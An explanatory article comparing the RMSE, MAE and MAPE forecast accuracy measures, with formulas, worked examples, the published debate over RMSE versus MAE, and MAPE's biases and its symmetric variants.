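# Comparing forecast accuracy with RMSE, MAE and MAPE

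## Forecast errors and the three common measures

Forecast accuracy is how close forecasts are to the values that later occur. To measure a method's accuracy, a forecaster uses the method to make many forecasts, subtracts each forecast from the value that occurred, and combines the errors into one number. Three such measures are common. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring sign. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the absolute errors after each is divided by the actual value.

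All three measures have been widely used for decades. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a 1982 survey that asked 145 forecasting experts which measure they preferred for comparing methods. Practitioners chose RMSE most often, although its value depends on the units of the data. MAPE was the primary measure in the M-competition, a contest among forecasting methods whose results were also published in 1982. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) notes that most textbooks recommended MAPE too, but advises against every measure the competition used.

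The value of each measure depends on the forecasting method, the length of the series, the test period and any adjustment of the data before scoring. Changing the units of the data changes RMSE and MAE but not MAPE. However, the same error gives a higher MAPE when the actual values are smaller.

### Time series, forecasts and horizons

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as the monthly sales of a product or the daily closing price of a share. A point forecast is a single number that estimates one future value of the series. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen point out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their open textbook on demand forecasting, that the outcome will almost never equal the point forecast exactly. They prefer forecasts that give a probability distribution, with a centre and a spread, but RMSE, MAE and MAPE score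 only point forecasts.

The forecast origin is the last time point whose data the forecaster may use. The horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the time being forecast. In a monthly series with a June origin, a forecast for July has a horizon of 1 and a forecast for September has a horizon of 3.

Two forecasts for the same month can therefore have different horizons. A June forecast that uses data up to May is one step ahead, and one that uses data only up to April is two steps ahead. Hyndman and Koehler distinguish two ways to collect a set of errors. The forecasts can share an origin and have different horizons, or share a horizon and have different origins. When they share an origin, averaging all the errors mixes short-range errors with long-range ones.

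Write yₜ for the actual value at time t and ŷₜ for the forecast of that value. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast:

eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

A positive error means the forecast was too low. Some forecasters subtract in the other order, so that a positive error means the forecast was too high. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen do so in *Error measures*, a later chapter of the same textbook. The order does not affect RMSE, MAE or MAPE, since all three remove the sign, but it reverses the sign of the plain average error. Forecasters use that average to detect bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low.

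### Training sets and test sets

Most forecasting methods have parameters, numbers that the forecaster must estimate from past data. The forecaster fits the method to one part of the series, the training set, and holds back a later part, the test set, only for scoring. Errors on the training set are called in-sample errors, or residuals. Errors on data not used to fit the method are called out-of-sample errors.

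In-sample errors measure how closely a method reproduces the values used to estimate its parameters. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, therefore warn that the size of the residuals does not reliably indicate the size of true forecast errors. A method with enough parameters can reduce its in-sample error to zero and still forecast badly. For example, a polynomial with twelve coefficients can pass exactly through any twelve monthly values, but its forecast for the thirteenth month may be far from the actual value.

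Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen demonstrate the effect in their chapter *Forecasting competitions*. They fit four models (a flat line, a sloping line, a parabola and a cubic curve) to the first 12 months of an irregular 18-month sales series and forecast the last six. Each step up in complexity lowers the average squared error on the training months but makes the forecasts for the test months worse, and the cubic curve has by far the largest test error. A more flexible curve can follow random fluctuations in the training months, but those fluctuations do not recur.

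In-sample and test errors can also differ because in-sample errors usually come from one-step forecasts, while test errors often come from forecasts many steps ahead.

An example on the fisheries forecasting page *Metrics* shows a typical gap between training and test errors. RMSE rises from 0.177 on the training set to 0.370 on the test set, and MAPE rises from 1.6% to 3.4%. The test set contains only two years, 1988 and 1989, so the test figures are calculated from just two errors.

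Errors can be smaller on the test set than on the training set, for example when the test set covers a calmer period. In an example from Hyndman's course slides, *Forecasting in R*, RMSE is 52.56 on the training set and 35.10 on the test set. MAE falls by about a quarter, from 39.43 to 29.98, but MAPE falls by more than half, from 12.6% to 5.8%. MAPE would fall more than MAE if the series were at a higher level during the test period, because the same error would then be a smaller percentage of the actual value.

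### Random walks and naive forecasts

Some series offer very little for a method to learn. A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable step:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here ε stands for independent random steps that average zero. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), share prices, wind speed and wind power come close to this pattern.

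The naive forecast repeats the last observed value at every horizon h:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ

If sales in June were 110 units, the naive forecast is 110 for every later month. For a random walk, no method can do better on average, because the next step is as likely to go up as down (if the steps are symmetric) and past values don't help predict which. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a more complex method may still beat the naive forecast on a particular random walk, but only by chance, and that a large enough dataset should show this.

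Even this best possible forecast has an error. At horizon h, the naive forecast misses by the sum of the h steps after the origin. If each step has a standard deviation of σ, the sum has a variance of hσ², and the RMSE over many such forecasts approaches σ√h. With σ equal to 10 units, the same method applied to the same series has an RMSE of about 10 for forecasts one step ahead and about 20 for forecasts four steps ahead.

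Plots can make the naive forecast look much better than it is. When the forecaster moves the origin forward after each new observation, the one-step naive forecasts form a copy of the series shifted by one step. Hewamalage and colleagues show that the two lines seem close together because the eye picks up the small horizontal distance between them instead of the vertical distance, which is the forecast error. From a single fixed origin, the naive forecast is a flat line. It looks unrealistic, but it is the best available forecast of a random walk.

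Many series have a seasonal pattern that the naive forecast misses. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier. With m for the number of periods in a cycle (12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern), the formula for horizons up to one full cycle is:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

The forecast for next January is last January's value. In daily data with a weekly pattern, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's value. For horizons longer than one cycle, the forecaster repeats the most recent complete cycle.

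*Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple methods by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, matches each of these forecasts to the kind of series for which it is optimal. The seasonal naive forecast is best when each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise. If a series fluctuates at random around a constant level, the average of all past values is the best forecast, and the naive forecast does worse because it carries the latest fluctuation forward.

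### The three formulas

Suppose that a forecaster has n forecasts and the n actual values that followed. Number the errors e₁ to eₙ and the actual values y₁ to yₙ. The three measures are then:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

MAPE = (100 / n) × (|e₁ / y₁| + |e₂ / y₂| + … + |eₙ / yₙ|)

The vertical bars mean the absolute value, which is the number without its sign. The factor of 100 in the last formula turns a fraction into a percentage. MAPE is undefined if any actual value is zero, because the formula divides by each actual value. The quantity under the square root in the first formula is the mean squared error (MSE), which some studies report without taking the root.

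Each formula removes the signs of the errors before averaging them. Otherwise errors of +2 and −2 would average zero, and two misses would count as perfect accuracy. *Error measures* gives an example in which a biased forecast has a lower MAE than an unbiased one. Actual sales alternate between 10 and 12 units for ten months. A constant forecast of 11 is unbiased because its errors of −1 and +1 average zero, but its MAE is 1. Another forecast rises and falls with sales but is 0.5 units too low every month, so it is biased, and its average error and MAE are both 0.5.

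RMSE also favors forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, while MAE favors forecasting their median.

### A worked example

Take four actual values, 100, 120, 80 and 200, with forecasts of 110, 115, 90 and 170.

| Actual | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error | Absolute percentage error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 110 | −10 | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 120 | 115 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 4.2% |
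| 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 170 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 15.0% |
| **Average** | | 3.75 | 13.75 | 281.25 | 10.4% |

The MAE is 13.75. The RMSE is the square root of 281.25, or about 16.8. The MAPE is about 10.4%.

The last forecast, which was 30 too low, has a different weight in each result. It contributes 900 of the 1,125 units of squared error, or 80%. It accounts for 55% of the total absolute error but only 36% of the summed percentage errors, because MAPE divides the error by a large actual value.

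Changing the units from tonnes to kilograms multiplies every actual value and every forecast by 1,000. Each error also grows by a factor of 1,000, since 1,000y − 1,000ŷ = 1,000e.

| Measure | Original data | Data multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| MAE | 13.75 | 13,750 |
| RMSE | 16.8 | 16,771 |
| MAPE | 10.4% | 10.4% |

MAE and RMSE are scale-dependent, which means that they are in the units of the data and change when the units change. Converting the data from kilograms to grams, for example, multiplies both measures by 1,000 and the MSE by a million. MAPE stays the same because the factor of 1,000 appears in both the error and the actual value and cancels out.

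The forecasts are equally good in kilograms and in tonnes, but the MAE changes with the unit, so it is hard to interpret without context. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen give the example of an MAE of 15, which would be excellent for a product with average demand of about 2,000 units but would suggest a series that is difficult to forecast if average demand were 30.

### What one error value combines

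MAPE removes the units, but a MAPE of 10.4% is still hard to judge on its own. *Can We Obtain Valid Benchmarks from Published Surveys of Forecast Accuracy?* (Kolassa, 2008) compares results from the M2-Competition, a later contest in the same series that used company sales data. At a horizon of one year, the best method had a MAPE of 23% on a pharmaceutical company's sales and 3.8% on a paper company's. The organisers attributed such differences to seasonality and noise in the data. A MAPE of 10% would have been very good on the pharmaceutical series and poor on the paper series.

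*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) splits expected log loss into two parts. Log loss is a penalty for probability forecasts that grows as the forecaster assigns less probability to the actual outcome. One part of the expected loss is irreducible and depends on the series and the information available to the forecaster. The other depends on how far the method's forecast is from the best possible one. Expected squared error, the quantity behind RMSE, splits in a similar way, but a single reported value gives only the total.

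The worked example also does not specify the design of the test. The arithmetic is the same whether the four forecasts share one origin and have horizons of 1 to 4, or come from four successive origins and each have a horizon of 1.

An error value on its own therefore cannot separate the answers to three questions:

- How good is the method, compared with others that could have used the same data?
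- How hard is the series to forecast, whatever the method?
- How did the forecaster set up the test, including the choice of origins, horizons and test period?

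## RMSE and MAE: units, large errors and the forecast each rewards

Squaring gives large errors more weight in RMSE than in MAE, so the forecast with the lowest expected RMSE sometimes differs from the one with the lowest expected MAE.

### Series on different scales

Multiplying a series and its forecasts by a positive number k, as when converting tonnes to kilograms, multiplies both RMSE and MAE by k. Adding the same constant to the series and the forecasts changes neither measure. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore multiplies RMSE and MAE by 1.8, while converting them from Celsius to kelvin leaves both unchanged.

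This does no harm when a forecaster compares two methods on one series, because the factor k applies to both, but it matters when errors are averaged over series of different sizes. Suppose a company tests two methods on ten products, nine with small sales and one with large sales, and each method makes one forecast per product.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absolute error on each small product | 5 | 10 |
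| Absolute error on the large product | 1,000 | 950 |
| MAE over all ten products | 104.5 | 104.0 |
| RMSE over all ten products | 316.3 | 300.6 |
| MAE with the large product in thousands | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| RMSE with the large product in thousands | 4.8 | 9.5 |

Method B's errors are twice as large as method A's on nine of the ten products, but its MAE and RMSE are lower because its error on the large product is 5% smaller. If the company records the large product's sales in thousands of units, method A has the lower MAE and RMSE, although the forecasts are the same. Squaring the errors gives the large product even more weight. In the original units, the nine small products make up 4.3% of method A's total absolute error but only 0.02% of its total squared error.

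Something similar happened in the M-competition. As Armstrong and Collopy recount, Zellner argued in 1986 that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data in *Apples, oranges and mean square error* (1988) and showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, likewise attributed good MSE results in the competition to a small number of series and the effects of scale.

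Armstrong and Collopy then tested whether RMSE ranked forecasting methods consistently across different groups of series. They divided 90 annual series from the competition into five groups of 18 and ranked 11 methods within each group. They did the same with 13 methods and 101 quarterly series. Across short and long horizons, the average correlation between groups' rankings was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE. It was highest, at 0.70, for a simple count of how often a method beat the naive forecast. For forecasts one year ahead, they estimated that 170 series would be required for RMSE to reach the same statistical significance as that count reached with 18.

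They concluded that forecasters should not use RMSE to compare accuracy across series. Their test pooled errors from series with different scales, so it is not evidence against RMSE on a single series. It also did not include MAE. They rated RMSE the most useful of their six measures for making decisions, because costs usually depend on the size of an error in real units.

In Carbone and Armstrong's 1982 survey of forecasting experts, academics preferred RMSE even more strongly than practitioners did. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the shares from that survey as 27% for squared error, 19% for absolute error and 9% for absolute percentage error. In three surveys of businesses published between 1995 and 2007, only 6% to 10% of respondents used squared error, while 44% to 52% used percentage errors. Researchers kept using squared error for longer, and 58 of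 the 63 forecasting papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used it.

### The relationship between RMSE and MAE

The variance of any set of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Apply this to the absolute errors. Their average is the MAE, and the average of their squares is the MSE, because squaring removes the sign anyway. Rearranging gives an identity that Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, uses to compare the two measures for ocean forecasts:

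RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The variance here divides by n, not n − 1. In the earlier example with four forecasts, the squared MAE is about 189.1 and the variance of the absolute errors is about 92.2, which add up to the MSE of 281.25.

A variance cannot be negative, so RMSE is never smaller than MAE. The two are equal only when all the errors have the same size. There is also an upper limit. Squaring the sum of the absolute errors gives the sum of their squares plus some products that cannot be negative, so:

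e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ² ≤ (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|)² = n² × MAE²

Dividing by n and taking square roots gives the upper limit, and together the two limits are:

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

RMSE reaches the upper limit when one forecast accounts for all of the error. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*, illustrated the range with sets of four errors that all had an MAE of 2. RMSE was lowest, at 2, when all four errors were of size 2, and highest, at 4, when three forecasts were perfect and the fourth was off by 8.

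Errors that follow a normal distribution with mean zero fall between these limits. If their standard deviation is σ, their RMSE approaches σ as the number of errors grows. Their MAE approaches the average distance of a normal variable from zero:

MAE → 2 ∫₀^∞ e × [1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−e² / 2σ²) de = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

For normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, the ratio of RMSE to MAE is √(π/2), or about 1.25. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, checked this by drawing random normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. In each of five sets of 100,000 errors, the RMSE was 1.00 and the MAE was 0.80.

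### Interpreting the ratio

The ratio is different for other error distributions. The Laplace distribution in the table below has a sharper peak and more extreme values than the normal distribution.

| Errors | RMSE divided by MAE |
|---|---:|
| All the same size | 1 |
| Spread evenly between −a and a | 1.15 |
| Normal with mean zero | 1.25 |
| Laplace with mean zero | 1.41 |
| One error, all other forecasts perfect | √n |

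The ratio of RMSE to MAE shows how uneven the errors are. Squaring it and subtracting 1 gives the variance of the absolute errors divided by MAE². Chai and Draxler cite an air-quality study in which the ratio ranged from 1.63 to 2.29. At 2.29, the standard deviation of the absolute errors is about twice their average, so a few errors must be much larger than the rest. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error? Use their ratio as well* (2022) recommends using the ratio alongside the two measures.

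In the example from Hyndman's course slides, the ratio of RMSE to MAE falls from 1.33 on the training set to 1.17 on the test set, so the test errors were more even in size as well as smaller.

The uneven errors behind a high ratio can come from a few unusual events, a mixture of calm and volatile periods, or pooling large and small series, and the ratio does not identify the cause. Poor forecasts can also have a low ratio. If every forecast is between 99 and 101 units too low, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Brassington notes that both measures approach the size of the bias as the bias grows, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

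A reader cannot convert a published RMSE to an MAE without the errors themselves or evidence about their distribution. Under the same limits, 100 forecasts with an RMSE of 10 could have an MAE anywhere from 1 to 10. Assuming normal errors with mean zero would give about 8, but the ratios in the air-quality study would give 4.4 to 6.1.

The conversion can even rank two methods in the wrong order. Four errors of size 5 have an MAE and an RMSE of 5. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 13 have a lower MAE, 4, but a higher RMSE, about 6.6. In *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) found an irregular relationship in real data too. They estimated monthly rainfall at South American weather stations, using the stations around each one. Stations with similar MAEs had quite different RMSEs, and the gap tended to be larger at some wetter locations near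 the equator.

### Mean and median forecasts

Suppose a forecaster knows the probability of every possible outcome but must give a single number f. If μ is the mean of the outcomes, the expected squared error is:

E[(y − f)²] = variance of y + (μ − f)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best forecast is the mean, f = μ. Taking the square root does not change which forecast is best, so the mean is also best for RMSE.

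Raising a forecast by one unit adds one to the absolute error for each outcome at or below the old forecast and subtracts one for each outcome at or above the new one. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected absolute error when more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it does so when more than half lies below. The best forecast is the median, which has at most half of the probability on either side.

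The mean and the median are the same in a symmetric distribution but differ in a skewed one, and sales are often skewed. Suppose a product's weekly sales are equally likely to be 2, 3, 4, 6 or 35 units. The median is 4 and the mean is 10.

| Forecast | Absolute errors | Expected MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4 (median) | 2, 1, 0, 2, 31 | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| 10 (mean) | 8, 7, 6, 4, 25 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

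The median has the lower MAE and the mean has the lower RMSE. Neither result says which forecast the shop should use. A manager who orders a year's stock needs the mean, because weekly forecasts of 4 add up to 208 units a year while expected sales are 520. For a product that sells nothing in most weeks, the median is zero, so a permanent forecast of no sales has the lowest expected MAE. (MAPE favours another forecast again, usually a lower one than the median.)

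Gneiting shows how far this can distort a comparison by simulating 100,000 days of an asset whose value is usually low but occasionally very high. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean for each day. Another, the pessimist, forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower MSE, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. If the statistician uses the same knowledge to forecast the median, the MAE falls to 0.86.

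Gneiting therefore recommends either telling forecasters the measure in advance or asking them specifically for the mean or the median. The 2023 paper *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* makes the same point about forecasts of violence. It argues that scoring mean forecasts by absolute error is incoherent, because a forecaster who had known the measure would have reported the median.

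The mismatch can also reverse a ranking between skilled forecasters. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five forecasters who predict the time until an event. When they forecast the mean, the best scores 0.987 on squared error and the runner-up 1.229. On absolute error, the runner-up is ahead with the same forecasts, at 0.706 against 0.729. When both forecasters give their medians instead, the original leader is ahead again, at 0.686 against 0.754.

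### Methods trained on different losses

A forecasting method usually has a loss function, the quantity its fitting procedure minimises on the training set. Training on squared error (L2 loss) pushes forecasts towards the mean, while training on absolute error (L1 loss) pushes them towards the median.

Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that compare methods by MAE but train only their own proposed method on absolute error, which puts the competing methods, trained on squared error, at a disadvantage. In the sales example, if two copies of the same model learned the same five outcomes perfectly, the copy trained on absolute error would forecast 4 and the copy trained on squared error would forecast 10. The first would have a 28% lower MAE, although it had learned no more about sales than the second. Scoring by RMSE would reverse the ranking.

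Training every method on the loss that matches the measure would make the test fairer. For methods that produce a full probability distribution, the test can instead use the median for MAE and the mean for RMSE.

It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. Fildes and Makridakis found little evidence that matching the training loss to the measure affects comparisons, and considered matching impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes. Hewamalage and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others in which a mismatch made no significant difference to final accuracy. Such results are plausible for roughly symmetric data, where the mean and the median are close. They are weaker evidence about very skewed data, such as sales of products that sell only occasionally.

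### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Willmott and Matsuura argued that researchers should compare average errors by MAE alone. In their view, RMSE depends on the average size of the errors, how much the sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. A rise in RMSE could therefore come from any of the three. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura later added that RMSE had made climate models look less accurate than they are.

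Chai and Draxler replied that the four-error examples prove only that RMSE and MAE are different measures, since sets of errors with the same RMSE can also have different MAEs. They preferred RMSE for normally distributed errors, and valued the extra weight it gives large errors because this helps reveal differences between models. But they did not consider RMSE superior in general, and recommended using several measures.

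Their simulation also weakens the objection about the number of errors. Although the upper limit on RMSE grows with √n, the RMSE of their random errors settled at 1.00 as n increased. RMSE does not rise steadily with sample size when the errors keep the same distribution.

Another disagreement concerned the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Willmott and two colleagues had argued in 2009 that measures based on squares break this rule. Their example used distances of 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is less than 2 + 3 but 4² is more than 2² + 3². Chai and Draxler pointed out that the example applies to MSE, and proved that RMSE obeys the rule.

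Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argued that neither measure is better in general and that the choice should depend on the distribution of the errors. The argument uses likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that a model assigns to the observed data. If the errors are independent and normal with a fixed standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the likelihood is:

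log L = constant − (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / 2σ²

The model with the highest likelihood is then the one with the lowest sum of squared errors, and so the lowest RMSE. For independent Laplace errors with a fixed spread b, the formula becomes:

log L = constant − (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / b

In this case, the model with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood. Hodson agrees with Chai and Draxler about normal errors, and with Willmott and colleagues that MAE is less sensitive to outliers. The disagreement goes back at least to 1920, when the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error was the best choice for normal errors. He let the astronomer Arthur Eddington respond in a footnote that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

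Hodson is more cautious than Chai and Draxler about reporting both measures. If the evidence clearly favours one error distribution, a second measure may only confuse the reader. But a reader who wants to compare the result with other studies, or to calculate the ratio of the two measures, needs both.

The likelihood argument is less useful for choosing between RMSE and MAE when outcomes are skewed. The normal and Laplace distributions are both symmetric, so the mean and the median are the same forecast under either one. For the product with sales of 2, 3, 4, 6 or 35, the mean and the median differ, and the forecaster must still decide which one the user needs.

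### Agreement in large samples

The choice of measure often matters less when a comparison covers many series. Armstrong and Collopy ranked the same 11 methods by six measures and found that the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.34 with 18 annual series to 0.68 with 90 series. The correlation between RMSE and MAPE rose only from 0.44 to 0.51, so their rankings still differed quite a lot.

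In a large empirical study of average ranks, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021) found only small discrepancies between measures, especially those of the same type. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, also write that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough, but they base this partly on the 2021 study.

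A larger sample mainly removes disagreements that arise by chance. It does not remove the effects of scale or skewness. The M-competition had 1,001 series, and five of them still dominated the RMSE rankings because of their scale. Because the shop's sales are skewed, a forecast of 4 will tend to have the lower MAE and a forecast of 10 the lower RMSE, however many weeks of sales it records.

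## MAPE: dividing each error by the actual value

Dividing by the actual value removes the units from MAPE, but the result still depends on the level of the series. An error of 5 is 10% of an actual value of 50 but 1% of an actual value of 500.

### Level and the position of zero

Adding a constant to both the data and the forecasts changes MAPE, unlike a change of units. If every actual value and forecast in the earlier four-point example rises by 1,000, RMSE stays at 16.8 but MAPE falls from 10.4% to 1.2%.

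MAPE also falls when the actual values grow and the errors stay the same size. Suppose forecasts of a product's sales miss by 10 units every month. RMSE is 10 throughout, but MAPE is 10% when sales are 100 units a month, 5% when they reach 200 and 2% when they reach 500. A manager who looked only at MAPE would think the forecasts had become five times as accurate. If the errors grew in proportion to sales instead, MAPE would stay at 10% while RMSE rose from 10 to 50.

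Temperature scales have different zero points, so the same forecasts have a different MAPE on each scale. Suppose two methods forecast the temperature for two days, and the actual temperatures are 2 °C and 20 °C. Method A misses by 1 °C on the cold day and 6 °C on the warm day, while method B misses by 2 °C and 3 °C.

| Scale | MAPE of method A | MAPE of method B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Celsius | 40.0% | 57.5% |
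| Fahrenheit | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Kelvin | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Method A has the lower MAPE in Celsius, but method B has the lower MAPE in Fahrenheit. Armstrong and Collopy therefore limit MAPE to data with a meaningful zero, where zero means none of the quantity, as with sales or population. The kelvin scale has such a zero, but an error as a percentage of the distance from absolute zero is of little use to someone planning for the weather.

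MAPE also gives errors different weights within a single series. As *Error measures* explains, it averages the absolute errors, weighting each by one divided by the actual value. An error of a given size therefore counts least at the peaks of a seasonal series. If electricity demand varies between 50 and 500 units, an error of 50 at the peak counts the same as an error of 5 at the lowest point. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against percentage errors for such series when the user needs to forecast the peaks.

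### Zeros, small values and negative values

MAPE is undefined when any actual value is zero, and zeros are common in real data. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler tested four simple forecasting methods on three series. Two of these, the monthly returns on Disney shares and the sales of a lubricant, contained zeros. Some forecasting software leaves out the periods with zero actual values, so the MAPE it reports covers only the remaining periods.

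Small actual values can also inflate MAPE. Suppose the third actual value in the four-point example were 1 instead of 80 and the forecast were 11 instead of 90. The forecast would still be 10 units too high, so RMSE and MAE would not change. But its percentage error would rise from 12.5% to 1,000%, raising MAPE from 10.4% to 257%.

MAPE can be calculated for negative values, but the result is hard to interpret. If a company loses 1 million dollars, a forecast of a 3 million dollar loss and a forecast of a 1 million dollar profit both have an error of 200%. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) shows that minimising MAPE on data that can take either sign produces estimates at or very close to zero, because an estimate of zero always has an error of 100%. Hewamalage and colleagues find machine-learning papers that nevertheless use MAPE for series with values between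 −1 and 1.

### High forecasts and low forecasts

For a positive actual value y and a non-negative forecast ŷ that is too low, the percentage error is:

(y − ŷ) / y = 1 − ŷ/y ≤ 1

The percentage error cannot exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high. If actual sales are 100 units, a forecast of zero has an error of 100% and a forecast of 500 has an error of 400%.

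Errors of equal size have equal percentages when the actual value is the same. For example, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10% away from an actual value of 100. The asymmetry appears when the forecast and the actual value are swapped. In an example from Makridakis (1993), a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 150 has an error of 33%, while a forecast of 150 for an actual value of 100 has an error of 50%.

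In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman admits that he and Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry backwards in their 2006 paper. They wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily, probably because they were thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error. But they had defined error as actual minus forecast, which makes that error negative.

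### The best forecast under MAPE

Because high forecasts can cost so much more, a forecaster can usually lower the expected MAPE by forecasting below the median. Gneiting, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2011, gives the exact result. Let f(y) be the probability density of a positive outcome y, and let x be the forecast. The expected absolute percentage error, as a fraction, is:

E[|y − x| / y] = ∫ |y − x| × f(y)/y dy

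Now divide f(y)/y by its total area, c, to obtain a new density, g(y) = f(y)/(cy). The expression becomes:

c ∫ |y − x| g(y) dy

This is c times the expected absolute error for an outcome with density g, which is proportional to f(y)/y. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best forecast under MAPE is the median of g. Dividing by y moves probability towards small outcomes, so this median is never above the median of f. It is sometimes much lower, as *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes.

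The same method works for the product whose weekly sales are equally likely to be 2, 3, 4, 6 or 35 units. Weighting each outcome by 1/y gives weights of 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.03, which add up to 1.28. The running total passes half of that, 0.64, at the second outcome, so the best forecast under MAPE is 3, below both the median of 4 and the mean of 10.

For a lognormal outcome, there is a simple formula. An outcome is lognormal if its logarithm, z = ln y, has a normal distribution. Write μ for the mean of z and σ² for its variance. Dividing the density by y multiplies the density of z by exp(−z), which gives:

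exp(−z) × exp[−(z − μ)² / 2σ²] = constant × exp[−(z − (μ − σ²))² / 2σ²]

The right-hand side is a normal curve with the same variance, centred at μ − σ². The median of z under the new density is therefore μ − σ², so the best forecast under MAPE is exp(μ − σ²). The ordinary median is exp(μ), and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2).

In *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, Kolassa uses the case where μ and σ² are both 1. The table shows the expected scores for his three forecasts and for a forecast of zero.

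| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.48 (mean) | 5.87 | 3.43 | 197% |
| 2.72 (median) | 6.13 | 3.06 | 113% |
| 1.00 (best under MAPE) | 6.83 | 3.60 | 68% |
| 0 | 7.39 | 4.48 | 100% |

The forecast with the lowest MAPE is less than a quarter of the mean. Even always forecasting zero gives a lower MAPE than forecasting the true mean or median.

This effect also occurs with symmetric distributions. *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (Kolassa and Martin, 2011) illustrates it with rolls of an ordinary die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 3 reduces it to 61%, and forecasting 2 reduces it to 52%, the lowest possible value.

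In Gneiting's simulated asset prices, outcomes very close to zero are so common that the area c is infinite. No best forecast exists, because a smaller positive forecast always has a better expected score. The pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05, has a MAPE about one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, warns that a company choosing between methods by MAPE will systematically select those that forecast too low. *Error measures* adds that a forecaster whose performance target is MAPE could be tempted to cut every forecast from the software by, say, 10%. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* finds that when analysts' forecasts of share prices are combined, methods that always give a figure below the mean or median generally score better on percentage errors. Dividing each error by the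 forecast instead of the actual value favours high forecasts.

### Symmetric MAPE

The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Swapping the two values no longer changes the percentage error, which is 40% either way in Makridakis's example.

Several incompatible formulas share the name or the idea. Hyndman's post traces the first to Armstrong in 1985. Flores halved it in 1986, Makridakis added an absolute value in 1993, and Chen and Yang changed the denominator again in 2004. The M3-Competition, a successor to the M-competition, used Armstrong's original version in its results, which appeared in 2000. The last two columns of the table show each formula's result for a forecast of 110 when the actual value is 100, and for a forecast of −14 when the actual value is 10.

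| Version | Formula for one forecast | 110 for 100 | −14 for 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Armstrong, M3 | 200 × absolute error ÷ (actual + forecast) | 9.5 | −1,200 |
| Flores | 100 × absolute error ÷ (actual + forecast) | 4.8 | −600 |
| Makridakis | 200 × absolute error ÷ absolute value of (actual + forecast) | 9.5 | 1,200 |
| Chen and Yang | 2 × absolute error ÷ (absolute actual + absolute forecast) | 0.095 | 2 |

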